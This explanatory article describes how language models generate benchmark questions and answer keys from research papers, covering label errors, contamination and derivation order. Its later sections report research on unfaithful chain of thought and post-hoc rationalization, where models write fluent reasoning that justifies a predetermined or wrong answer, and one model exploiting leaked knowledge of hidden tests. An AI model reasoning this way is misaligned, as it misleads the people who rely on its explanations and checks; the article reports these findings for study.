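# Generating benchmark questions and answers from research papers with a language model

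## What a benchmark item is and why models now write them

A benchmark is a set of questions with stored answers that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. Many benchmarks test large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and reply in text. The model answers every question, and software checks each reply against the stored answer, producing a score that can be compared with other models' scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency, describes such tests as a common measurement instrument, particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. For a long time people wrote both the questions and the answers. Language models can now write them too, using sources such as research papers.

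### Items, gold labels and scores

A test item is one question together with the final answer that counts as correct, which researchers call the reference answer or gold label. In *EternalMath*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from recent mathematics papers. One of its questions is about a graph, meaning a network of points and lines. The points are all the possible orderings of n objects, and a line joins two orderings whenever a single cycle through all n objects turns one into the other. A table called the adjacency matrix records which points share a line, and adding up the absolute values of its eigenvalues gives the graph's energy. The task is to find the energy when n = 181, and the gold label is 2^180 × 180!, a number of 384 digits.

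The item also includes a derivation, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to the gold label. Here the steps are to identify the graph as one from a paper by Mahdi Ebrahimi, apply Ebrahimi's theorem that the energy is 2^(n−1) × (n−1)! for prime n, and substitute n = 181. If the question had asked for the general formula, the answer would have been a copied label, one that already appears in the paper. The value at n = 181 is a derived label because the generating system had to work it out, though only by a single substitution. A hallucinated label does not appear in the paper, and no valid derivation leads to it.

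The usual score is accuracy, which Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, compute as the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. For N items, with aᵢ the model's answer to item i and gᵢ the gold label,

score = (1/N) × Σ [aᵢ matches gᵢ],

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* sets out the same rule for a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and there a model that submits nothing also gets 0. What counts as a match varies. With multiple-choice questions a program only has to compare letters. Ma and colleagues use a computer algebra package, so that 2^180 × 180! and the same number written out in full both earn the point. For free-text answers Majurski and Matuszek have another language model judge. In every case the comparison is with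 gᵢ. The true answer appears nowhere in the formula.

### Hallucination in a stored answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model produces as fluently as a true one. One response to the graph question contains both. The model correctly determined that the graph falls into two separate halves. It then took the factor 4 from the case n = 3, where the energy is 4 × 2!, and answered 4 × 180! for n = 181, although the factor is already 16 at n = 5. Ma and colleagues classify the error as a logical hallucination, their term for invented mathematical properties or rules.

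In a chat, that error reaches one person, who may doubt it and ask again. If the model writing the benchmark makes the same error and stores 4 × 180! as the gold label, every model that correctly answers 2^180 × 180! is marked wrong each time the benchmark is run, and any model that repeats the error is marked right. Nobody can detect the bad label from the final percentage alone.

Newer models hallucinate less. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, reports a rate of 4.2% on an internal hallucination test, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That test does not measure answers derived from papers. Still, an error rate of a few per cent would be serious in an answer key, because the leading models' scores on a benchmark often differ by no more than that.

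Benchmarks had faulty references before models began writing them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that human engineers had screened for quality, and the tests run on the submitted code serve as the gold label. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one model had not solved consistently, in which engineers found material flaws in 59.4%. In one task, the tests import a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. Because the audit covered only tasks the model had struggled with, the percentage does not apply to the whole set. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, which is about a sixth of the 500 even if all the others are sound.

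### Generator, solver and checker

A language model can play three roles in making and using a benchmark. As generator, it writes the question and the reference answer. As solver, it answers the question without seeing the reference answer, either to measure the model or to help test the item. As checker, it judges whether an item is sound, which an ordinary program can sometimes do too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems, all of which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. In the corrected version a month later, Epoch AI had changed or removed 147 of the 350 problems.

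One model may fill all three roles. In Majurski and Matuszek's experiments, Llama 4 Maverick was one of the generators and also graded the correctness of every generated answer, including its own. Ma and colleagues report the cost of generating their problems at Gemini 3 Pro's prices. They also had Gemini 3 Pro solve the problems to screen them for difficulty, then ranked it on the finished benchmark. Using one model in several roles saves effort but can lead to self-bias, the advantage a model gains on a benchmark because it generated that benchmark.

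### When people wrote the questions

People built datasets of questions about research papers before models could write the questions. The best-known early one is QASPER, which Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021) built from 1,585 papers on natural language processing and described in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*. Twenty-five people read only a paper's title and abstract and wrote down what they wanted to know. Fifty-one others looked for the answers in the full text and marked the passages that supported them. The work paid an average of $25 an hour and produced 5,049 questions. Dasigi and colleagues checked the answers to 100 of the questions that several people had answered. They found that 75.8% of the answers were correct and that 98% of the questions had at least one correct answer. Researchers still use QASPER. For example, *Does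 Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) uses 4,303 of its questions to compare search methods.

In a more recent example, *ELAIPBENCH*, people filled roles much like those of generator, checker and solver. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 annotators with published work in AI. Ten wrote multiple-choice questions about papers they knew well, four tried to reach the answer from the writer's quoted evidence alone, and six tried to answer from the paper without that evidence. Of the questions that reached the evidence test, 38% failed it at the first attempt and went back to their writers. The final benchmark has 403 questions on 137 papers.

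### Why builders turned to models

Expert time is expensive. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) puts the pay of the specialists who wrote and validated GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at about $100 an hour. Ma and colleagues report that Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, had nearly 1,000 contributors and a $500,000 prize pool. Model calls for their own system cost less than $10 per finished problem. The tool in *YourBench* (2025), which writes tests from documents a user supplies, rebuilt seven subject sections of an older benchmark, MMLU, from Wikipedia pages for under $15 in total.

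The cost difference is smaller when the comparison is with a modest human project. Dai and colleagues spent about 50,000 yuan, or 124 yuan (roughly $17) a question. A generator certainly saves the time spent recruiting people and waiting for their work. Rebuilding each MMLU section took under five minutes.

Speed matters because benchmarks stop distinguishing the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score near the highest level yet observed and the differences between them are too small to tell from chance. The paper divides the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by its standard error (roughly, the size of gap that chance alone would produce) to get R, then computes exp(−R²), an index that approaches 1 as the top scores converge. Of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher on this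 index. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, the six models that OpenAI compares all score between 92.6% and 96.0%. Harder questions delay saturation only briefly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a run in which GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of FrontierMath's top tier; GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on the corrected version.

A language model can quickly write a replacement for a saturated benchmark and can make it large. The larger size probably helps, since Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation among benchmarks with more items. Their data do not show that model-written questions take longer to saturate. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, and fully synthetic benchmarks show little saturation so far but are too recent to judge.

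Another problem is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. OpenAI likens it to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam. When OpenAI checked three leading models for contamination from SWE-bench Verified, each could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Contamination can also hide a bad reference. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, and in its chain of thought for one of them, it used knowledge of a later release of the software to guess what the hidden tests required.

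New papers offer a way round this. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains, for a set of open problems, that a model cannot have learned a solution that didn't exist when its training data ended. The same holds for a result in a paper published last week, and Ma and colleagues estimate that about 300,000 papers appear each year in mathematics alone. The protection is temporary, because companies will probably train models on the paper eventually. The training data will then include any label copied from the paper, even if nobody has published the benchmark.

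All this assumes that a model can write questions worth asking. Majurski and Matuszek argue that it can, because a model can reliably write a question and its answer with the document open, while answering the same question without the document is much harder. Dai and colleagues object that a generator is limited by its own comprehension, so its questions lack depth and variety. The first argument is a good one for copied labels, where the answer is in the text, but it is weaker for derived labels, because the generator has to reason beyond the text and may do so incorrectly even with the paper open.

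### From paper to finished item

Procedures differ between projects, but the stages are broadly similar. Builders choose the papers and the passages that can support a question. The tool in *YourBench*, for instance, converts each document to a uniform text format, splits it into passages and summarizes the whole. The generator writes a question and a gold label, usually with a derivation or other justification. A source check then tests whether the paper supports the item, and a checker may go through the derivation step by step. Solvers may also work the question independently, so that an agreement filter can drop the item unless they reach its gold label. Builders also remove near-duplicates and questions that are easy for every model. The remaining items form the benchmark, and its label error rate is the share of them whose gold label is wrong or undefined.

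## From a paper to a question

Researchers write papers for people who already know the field, so very little of a paper can serve as a test question as it stands. The notation makes sense only to someone who has read the earlier pages, and many results have no single answer that a program could compare with a model's reply. Benchmark builders therefore discard nearly all of the text they start with.

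### Collecting and parsing papers

For *RealMath*, Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025) took 4,000 mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between May and September 2022. They downloaded each paper's source in LaTeX, the typesetting code that most mathematicians write in, and got usable files for 3,922. LaTeX keeps the formulas exact, and authors normally mark where each theorem begins and ends. The papers contained 14,747 theorems.

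For *Automated MCQA Benchmarking at Scale* (2025), Gokdemir, Getty and colleagues, based mainly at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, collected 14,115 full papers and 8,433 abstracts on cancer and radiation biology. (MCQA stands for multiple-choice question answering.) A parser extracted plain text from the PDFs, and a small language model for biomedical text then helped split it by subject into 173,318 chunks.

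*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes ArXivMath, a benchmark that researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT renew every month from the previous month's papers. The generator first receives only a paper's title and abstract, so the full paper doesn't need to be parsed at this stage. Later, a text-recognition model converts the full paper to text for a round of corrections.

Neither mathematics benchmark tests whether the theorems are true, so an error in a paper can end up in the answer key. Zhang and colleagues accept this risk because they expect such errors to be rare and argue that using only peer-reviewed papers would narrow the selection too much. As a precaution, ArXivMath uses a model with internet access to check whether at least one author has a record of publishing in the area. It also drops papers that mention help from AI.

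### Theorems, passages and abstracts

Zhang and colleagues had a model, o3-mini, read the 14,747 theorems and keep only those with a single exact answer. It kept 407, fewer than 3%. The model then wrote 401 question-answer pairs from these, and a filter for trivial questions left 280, or one for every 14 papers.

Only some fields of mathematics produce many questions. Combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement, accounts for 29% of the questions from this batch, and the analysis of partial differential equations for about 1%. This is partly because theorems that count something usually give an exact answer, which theorems that estimate something usually don't. A model's RealMath score therefore depends heavily on how good it is at combinatorics.

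Gokdemir and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write one question for every chunk, whether or not the chunk contained anything worth asking about. They then used a second prompt to give each question a single score from 1 to 10 for clarity, accuracy, the plausibility of the wrong options and educational value. They kept the 16,680 of 173,318 questions that scored at least 7, just under 10%. This rule is harder to audit than the one in RealMath. Anyone can check whether a theorem gives an exact value, but a 7 out of 10 for four qualities at once has no such definite meaning, and a question with a doubtful answer could still reach 7 if it was clearly worded.

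For ArXivMath, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reads the abstracts and writes a question only when an abstract contains one exact answer that the paper proves. This yields about 200 candidates a month, of which about 30 pass the automatic filters and a final human review. The final number varies, and LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists 49 problems in the June 2026 edition.

Questions written from abstracts tend to be about a paper's main result, but abstracts often leave out technical assumptions. A theorem usually includes more of its assumptions, but it may be a minor result and may use notation defined ten pages earlier. A chunk of text can come from any part of a paper, so this method also works in fields without theorems, but the chunk may be a summary of somebody else's work or a list of reagents.

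### Writing the question

One RealMath question began as a theorem about Peisert graphs. These are networks in which the number of points, q, is an even power of a prime such as 3, 7 or 11 (one that leaves remainder 3 on division by 4). Anwita Bhowmik and Rupam Barman had given the number of triangles in such a graph as

q(q − 1)(q − 5)/48.

The generator wrote a question about the number of triangles as a function of q and stored the correct formula as the gold label. Each of the q points has (q − 1)/2 neighbours, so there are q(q − 1)/4 lines, and the two ends of any line have (q − 5)/4 neighbours in common. Multiplying the number of lines by the number of common neighbours counts every triangle three times, once for each side, so dividing by 3 gives the formula, q(q − 1)(q − 5)/48. With q = 9 there are 6 triangles.

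Zhang and colleagues also give an example of a theorem they rejected. It states that a certain constant Γ(X) is less than 1/2 for every uniformly convex Banach space X, a kind of vector space with a well-behaved notion of length. If a question asked for a bound on Γ(X), a model could answer that it is less than 1, which is true but weaker. The model could also answer that it is less than 0.4, and the grader would then need a proof to know whether the model had improved on the theorem or made a mistake.

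The generator also has rules for wording. When a theorem has the form "if A, then B", the question must ask about B, since conditions other than A might also lead to B. When a theorem equates two complicated expressions, the question asks for their difference, so the answer is 0. That answer is unique but easy to guess, and ArXivMath discards any question whose answer is 0 or 1.

Another rule is to keep to the exact scope of the theorem, and a single lost word can break it. Zhang and colleagues introduce their method with a theorem on permutations, the possible orderings of the numbers 1 to n. It counts the orderings that meet three conditions:

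- 123-avoiding: no three numbers appear in increasing order from left to right.
- Centrosymmetric: numbers at equal distances from the two ends add up to n + 1.
- Shallow: a technical condition that compares how far the numbers have moved with how many swaps would put them back.

For even n, there are n²/4 + 1 shallow 123-avoiding centrosymmetric permutations. The example question leaves out "shallow" and asks for the number of 123-avoiding centrosymmetric permutations. For n = 4, these are 2143, 2413, 3142, 3412, 4231 and 4321, which makes six. The gold label gives five, because 3412 is not shallow. A solver that can see the earlier pages of the paper might supply the missing word, but one that answers the question as written gets no credit. Comparing only the label with the paper would miss the problem, because the two agree.

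### Making the question answerable without the paper

A question is self-contained if someone who knows the field can understand and answer it without seeing the paper. The instructions to the ArXivMath generator include an example of a question that isn't self-contained. It asks for which odd values of b the equation (2^k − 1)(b^k − 1) = x^n has no solution in positive integers "according to the stated result". That result is in the abstract, which the solver never sees.

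Builders can avoid this problem by giving the solver the missing text. Zhang and colleagues supply everything in the paper up to the theorem. When they withheld it, the accuracy of the model o4-mini on their 111 computer-science questions fell from 42.3% to 21.6%. Some questions became meaningless, such as one about the value of gcover(BF(r)), notation defined only in the paper. Others still made sense but were harder, because the earlier pages contained intermediate results that help with the proof. A score with the text supplied therefore depends partly on how well a model uses a long document. The introduction may also give away the answer, so Zhang and colleagues use a model to check for this.

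The alternative is to put whatever is missing into the question. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) did this for lemmas, the smaller results on the way to a theorem. One of its examples is "If F is reciprocal, then G and H are even." Nobody can prove this without knowing what the letters stand for. The repaired version adds three definitions from the source paper: F is a function on the positive numbers with F(x) = F(1/x), G(t) is F(e^t), and H(t) is G(t) + 1. The proof then takes one line. G is even because G(−t) = F(e^(−t)) = F(e^t) = G(t), and H is even because it is G plus a constant.

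A model repaired lemmas better when it read everything before the lemma than when a search tool picked out paragraphs likely to be relevant. GPT-5 both made and checked the repairs. Of 376 lemmas, 78.5% passed as self-contained after full reading, compared with 49.4% after the search, but full reading used five to ten times as many tokens.

Mathematicians then looked at lemmas that a model had passed, and they agreed with the model in 75.5% to 96.5% of cases, depending on the set-up. The top figure, for Gemini 2.5 Pro judging its own repairs, is probably too high. GPT-5 rechecked 254 lemmas that Gemini had passed, accepting 183 and rejecting 71. On inspection, all 183 accepted lemmas and 17 of the rejected ones were self-contained, which is 200 of 254, or 79%.

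ArXivMath repairs questions in a second pass. Gemini receives the question, the answer and the full paper, and can keep, edit or discard the question. Edits must be as small as possible, add only what the question needs to be complete, and not make the problem easier. Gemini can't change the answer, which prevents a repair from introducing a new wrong one. If the full paper shows that the original answer is wrong, Gemini must discard the question. A person reviews the remaining questions, then reviews them again after models have attempted them, because the models' answers sometimes reveal an ambiguity that the first review missed.

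Gokdemir and colleagues only tell the generator not to refer to the source text. This should remove phrases such as "in this study", but a question can still depend on the study without saying so, for instance when its answer holds only for the cells or the radiation dose in one experiment.

### Answer formats

The Argonne questions have seven options, one of them correct. Multiple choice suits almost any subject and makes grading simple. LiveMathematicianBench uses it for monthly questions from new mathematics papers, while RealMath and ArXivMath require the answer itself. However, a model can score points on multiple-choice questions by guessing or by ruling options out. With seven options, guessing earns about 14%. The weakest model that Gokdemir and colleagues tried scored 17.6%, but a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, scored 83% before they gave it any source text or reasoning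 from a larger model. Many of the questions probably test general knowledge of the field or have wrong options that are easy to spot. The generator also has to write six wrong answers as well as the right one. If one of the six is true, the question has two correct answers, but only one earns the point.

Short exact answers, such as a number or a formula, are much harder to guess, and the generator has to get only one thing right. A correct reply may be written in a different form from the gold label, so Zhang and colleagues have GPT-4o compare them. ArXivMath uses a program built on SymPy, an algebra package, with a model as a second check. The program and the model disagree on fewer than 1% of answers, and people review those cases.

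Asking for open answers, such as proofs, lets builders use results that have no short exact answer. Peyronnet and colleagues get hundreds of lemmas from a week of papers, and they estimate that the exact-answer method yields tens of problems a month. But a proof has no gold label to match, so a model has to judge each one. Mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs from the first edition and found that 67% to 83% of those the judge had accepted were correct, depending on the model.

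*Beyond Benchmarks* describes a way to make open answers easier to grade. For a companion benchmark, BrokenArXiv, the generator changes a true statement from an abstract into a plausible false one, which solvers must try to prove. If the source paper is right, any proof of the false statement must be wrong, so the judge mainly has to check whether the response presents one.

### Copied and derived labels

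In the Peisert question the generator found the answer in the paper. The documentation of EvalScope, a tool for running benchmarks, includes an ArXivMath item with a different kind of label. The question is about a formula that resembles a polynomial in n, except that its coefficients a₀, …, a_{d−1} may vary periodically with n. It asks for the sum of the indices i for which aᵢ is constant. The gold label is r(2d − r − 1)/2, where r is the dimension of a space that the question defines. Adding up the r highest indices gives exactly this:

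(d − r) + (d − r + 1) + … + (d − 1) = r(2d − r − 1)/2.

The paper's result is presumably that the r highest coefficients are the constant ones, and the sum is an extra step. According to the prompts in *Beyond Benchmarks*, some questions include such steps solely to make the answer easier to verify. A program can check one formula more easily than a list of indices.

The formula for triangles is a copied label and the sum of indices is, on this reading, a derived one. A checker can verify a copied label by finding the statement in the paper and confirming that the question asks for the same thing under the same conditions. To verify a derived label, the checker has to repeat the calculation, because the paper supplies only the starting point. The expression r(2d − r − 1)/2 may appear nowhere in the paper, so a checker that only searched the text for it would reject a correct item.

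Derived labels also have an advantage, which is that a model that memorized a theorem from its training data may still have to work out the answer. This is only a small obstacle when the extra step is a short sum or the substitution of n = 181 into a known formula. A longer calculation is harder for both the solver and the generator. Both mathematics benchmarks keep the step short. Zhang and colleagues require an answer based solely on the theorem, and ArXivMath requires one that follows directly from the abstract.

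Some labels are difficult to classify. Gokdemir and colleagues have the generator summarize and expand on each chunk before it writes a question. A correct option that comes from the expansion is not in the chunk, and may rest only on what the model learned about biology in training. Such a label counts as hallucinated, even if it is true, unless it has a valid derivation or support elsewhere in the paper.

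### Questions that chain facts together

A generator can also produce derived labels by joining facts from different texts. Researchers call each fact in the chain a hop. Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2026) built a chemistry benchmark this way in *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They split the introductions of papers from ChemRxiv, a chemistry preprint server, into chunks of at most 128 words. Models then extracted the chemicals in each chunk and the relations between them as triples, such as (HCl, dissolves in, water).

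The triples form a network. The system picks a path through the network whose links all come from different texts, so that a solver has to combine several sources. For each link, o3-mini writes a simple question whose answer is the first member of the triple. It then merges the simple questions into one, working back from the end of the path.

The prompt for merging contains an example with three facts: methane oxidizes to carbon dioxide, photosynthesis uses carbon dioxide, and photosynthesis produces oxygen. The merged question is what oxidizes to a substance that goes into a process that results in oxygen, and the answer is methane. In a real item of this kind, one of the source texts would contain the word "methane", but none would give it as the answer to the merged question, so the label is derived.

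The example also has more than one right answer. Ethanol and glucose oxidize to carbon dioxide too, and hydrogen fits because it oxidizes to water, which photosynthesis also uses. Each extra hop in a question can introduce another right answer.

Khodadad and colleagues had a model check each simple question for this fault and then check the whole path. They also revised the system over three rounds of comments from chemists, and the share of acceptable questions rose from 5% to 90%. The finished benchmark, ChemComp, has 1,188 questions with one to four hops. In a random sample of 120, experts rated 83 perfect, 25 good and 12 poor. Most of the poor ones had several valid answers, and questions with more hops were more likely to be poor.

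Khodadad and colleagues tested 13 models, which answered 34% of the questions correctly on average, and 66% when they could read the passages behind every hop. Accuracy generally fell as the number of hops rose, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of the reasoning. Ambiguity probably accounts for some of the fall, because questions with more hops more often have other correct answers, and the grader accepts only the stored one.

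## Asking for a derivation with the answer

A checker can't look up a derived label in the paper, so builders often ask the generator for a derivation as well as an answer.

### The question-rationale-label format

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, describe a system called BenchMaker that writes each item in four parts:

item = {q, r, o, a}

Here q is the question, r is the rationale (the paper's word for the derivation), o is the set of multiple-choice options, and a is the label (the letter of the correct option).

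BenchMaker's only input is a written description of what the test should measure, which can be as short as the word "Prealgebra". The generator has no source text, so it has to produce every label from its own knowledge and reasoning. The same four-part format also suits items based on papers, where the derivation can start from facts in the text.

One BenchMaker item is about three proteins and four locations in a cell. Each location must contain at least one of the proteins, and the question is how many arrangements are possible. The options are 2187, 2401, 4096 and 2048, and the label is B, for 2401. A derivation would show that each location can hold any combination of the three proteins except none, which leaves 2³ − 1 = 7 possibilities, so four locations give 7⁴ = 2401. It would also explain the wrong option 4096, which is 8⁴, the result of ignoring the "at least one" condition.

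A stored derivation also makes a multiple-choice question easier to convert into an open one. Yuan and colleagues converted their mathematics questions by deleting the options and keeping the worked solution as the reference. On the hardest questions, the average error rate of the models they tested rose from 76.8% to 86.5%, probably because the models could no longer use the options as clues.

### A worked example: the number needed to treat

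An invented item shows how a derivation can go wrong. Suppose a paper on a clinical trial reports that 12% of patients on a placebo had a heart attack within a year, compared with 9% of patients on a drug. The generator writes a question whose answer is the number needed to treat, the number of patients who must take the drug for a year to prevent one heart attack. The paper doesn't give this number, so the generator has to derive it.

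The correct calculation divides 1 by the absolute risk reduction, which is the difference between the two rates:

1 / (0.12 − 0.09) = 1 / 0.03 = 33.3

Doctors usually round this up to a whole patient, so the gold label should be 34.

The generator instead uses the relative risk reduction, which is the same difference divided by the placebo rate, or 0.03 / 0.12 = 0.25. It then calculates 1 / 0.25 and stores 4 as the gold label.

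The only mistake in this derivation is that it puts the relative risk reduction into a formula that needs the absolute one. Both event rates are in the paper, the drug did cut the risk by 25% in relative terms, and the divisions are correct. But the resulting label, 4, is hallucinated and badly wrong. If it were right, treating 100 patients would prevent 25 heart attacks, although only 12 would have happened without the drug.

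### What a derivation is for

Writing out the steps can improve the answer. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and each token is influenced by everything the model has written so far. Once it has written that the absolute reduction is 3 percentage points, it only has to divide 1 by 0.03. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared five small models with and without written reasoning. On a test of logical deduction, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B rose from 65.4% to 89.6% when it reasoned first. On spotting anachronisms in statements about history, the same model's accuracy barely changed, and that of the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, fell from 77.6% to 67.2%. A generator is therefore likely to benefit most when a label takes several steps to derive, and much less when the generator only has to recall or copy a fact.

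A derivation also makes errors easier to find. A checker given only the number 4 has to solve the problem again to verify it. With the derivation, it can find the line that uses 25% in place of the absolute reduction.

However, a checker may also follow a bad derivation. In *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026), one model wrote its reasoning and a second model read that reasoning before answering the same question. When the first model was right and the second had been wrong on its own, the second switched to the correct answer in 64% to 74% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The researchers then had the first model insert a serious error into its reasoning while keeping the length and tone. Second models that had been right on their own switched to a wrong answer in 28% to 49% of cases.

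Those figures probably overstate the danger for a checker. The second model had instructions to use the reasoning supplied, whereas a checker would have instructions to look for mistakes. Annotators also judged about a quarter of a sample of the altered derivations incoherent, so some of the errors may have come from confusion. The effect varied greatly with the model that wrote the reasoning. On school-level arithmetic problems, altered reasoning from Phi4-Reasoning overturned 77% of correct answers, compared with 15% for reasoning from DeepSeek-R1-14B.

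Derivations also make partial credit possible. If a solver correctly subtracts 9% from 12% but then divides incorrectly, a grader that follows a derivation can give credit for the correct set-up, while one that compares only final answers gives nothing. A grader that follows a derivation can also mark down a correct answer with faulty reasoning. When Yuan and colleagues had a model judge their generated items, it gave half a point to a solution with the right final answer but mistakes in its reasoning. A solution with a wrong final answer still scored zero, even if the earlier steps were good.

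Grading the reasoning can change which model ranks first. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025), in *IMProofBench*, scored complete proofs and final answers separately on research-level mathematics. Grok-4 did best on final answers, with 52% correct, but GPT-5 did best on proofs, giving a fully correct one for 22% of the problems. But partial credit depends on a sound reference. If the stored derivation uses the relative reduction, a solver that correctly uses the absolute one could lose points for its method as well as its answer.

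### Before the label, after it, or in a separate run

Let x be everything the generator has in front of it (the instructions, the source text and the question), c the derivation and y the label. The notation P(c | x) means the probabilities with which the model writes different derivations when it has seen x. There are three common arrangements:

- **Derivation before label.** The model draws c from P(c | x) and then y from P(y | x, c). The label can benefit from the written steps, and it can also inherit a mistake in them.
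- **Label before derivation.** The model draws y from P(y | x) and then c from P(c | x, y). The written steps come too late to affect the label.
- **Derivation in a separate run.** One run produces y. Another run, which can't see y, draws its own derivation from P(c | x) and reaches its own answer.

*Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes the label-first order as a way to save money. Its instruction to the model is to "state the final result first, then justify". Software can then stop the model once it has given the result, so the user doesn't pay for the justification. The instruction may still affect the answer, because the model reads it beforehand, but the justification, which comes after it, can't. The label-first order therefore suits a user who only wants an answer, but not a benchmark builder who wants the derivation to improve the label.

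In the clinical example, a generator that writes the derivation first may start from the absolute reduction and get 33.3, or start from the relative reduction and get 4. If it writes 4 first, it then has to write a derivation that justifies 4. A separate run that doesn't see the 4 doesn't have to justify it. If the separate run gets 34, the builder learns that something is wrong, but not yet which answer to keep. If the separate run makes the same mistake about relative risk, the two answers agree and the builder doesn't detect the error.

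The parts of a finished item may not appear in the order the model worked them out. In BenchMaker's final output, the derivation comes before the options and the label. But the prompt first requires an analysis in which the generator drafts the question, works out the correct answer and plans the wrong options, so the answer is already in the text when it writes the derivation. The analysis includes some checks for errors, but the derivation may still be closer to a justification of that answer than to a fresh attempt at the question.

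When a theorem states the answer, as with the formula for triangles in RealMath, a generator given the theorem has the answer in its input, whether it writes the derivation or the answer first. It can produce an independent derivation only in a second run without that part of the paper, and that run may fail simply because the problem is research-level. For a label derived from other values, such as the number needed to treat, the second run can include the event rates without the answer.

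### Justification after the fact

A derivation written after the label tends to justify it because the model is continuing text that already contains the label. Documents rarely state one answer and then derive another, so a model trained on them will usually write steps that lead to the stated answer. If the label is 4 and the correct answer is 34, the model can reach 4 by using the relative risk reduction.

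Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured this dependence. They were preparing training data, for which developers often have good answers but no reasoning, and so have a model write reasoning that connects each question to its answer. One of their measures compares how uncertain the model is about each next token with and without the answer in view:

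anchoring = average over tokens of [H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far)]

H is entropy, which measures the uncertainty in the model's predictions of what comes next. It is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one option. A large difference means that providing the answer made the predictions much less uncertain, so the answer strongly influenced the derivation.

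Peng and colleagues measured how much a derivation depends on the answer, using a scale with a derivation written without the answer near the bottom and a plain copy of the answer near the top. An ordinary request for reasoning scored 47.5. When they told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, the score rose to 52.5, even though the derivations shared slightly fewer words with the answer and so looked more independent of it. The researchers attribute the rise to the model having to keep track of the answer in order to avoid mentioning it.

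A better approach was to have the model first write an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5", and then fill it in. This reduced the score to 33.3. The model could see the answer at both stages, so the outline weakened the answer's influence but did not remove it.

These experiments used general requests from a chatbot comparison site. Most of the answers were longer than a benchmark label, and the reference answers were meant to be good. The experiments show that a visible answer influences the derivation, but not how often a model will write a derivation that supports a wrong number. A benchmark builder can avoid the problem more directly by hiding the label from the run that writes the derivation.

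### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Even when the derivation comes first, the model may have settled on its answer before writing the derivation. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer. Cox and colleagues trace doubts about faithfulness to two papers from 2023. Turpin and colleagues found that models could give convincing explanations for answers that a bias in the prompt had caused, and Lanham and colleagues found that larger models sometimes ignored their own written reasoning when answering.

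Cox and colleagues recorded each model's internal activity just before it began to reason, and used a simple statistical test, called a probe, to predict from that activity whether the model would eventually answer yes or no. They scored the probe by how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For anachronisms, the score was at least 0.988 in all five models. For logical deduction, it was between 0.688 and 0.878, which fits the finding that written reasoning helped most on that task.

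They also replaced the reasoning with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the model changed its answer in at most a fifth of cases. When they altered the model's internal activity to push it towards the wrong answer, it often wrote reasoning that supported that answer. In one case, a model judging a sentence about sport wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

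The faulty reasoning took two main forms. Sometimes the model invented a false premise, as it did with Messi, and sometimes its premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. Both could occur in the clinical example. A generator that had already settled on 4 might falsely write that the absolute risk reduction is 25%, or it might correctly calculate 1 / 0.03 and still give 4 as the answer.

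The five models are small and the tasks have only two possible answers, so these results may not apply to a current generator working through a long calculation. When Cox and colleagues repeated the intervention on a model trained to reason, the intervention rarely changed the answer. The weaker results on logical deduction also suggest that when a model can't find the answer immediately, its answer depends partly on the written steps.

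The derivation in an answer key doesn't have to reflect how the model reached the answer. A mathematician can guess a result and prove it later, and the proof is just as good. Similarly, if every step from the event rates to 34 is valid, it doesn't matter how the generator first arrived at 34. But research on faithfulness shows that the presence of a derivation alone isn't evidence that the label is correct. A model can also write a fluent derivation for a wrong answer, so a person or a program still has to check the steps.

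### Proof sketches taken from papers

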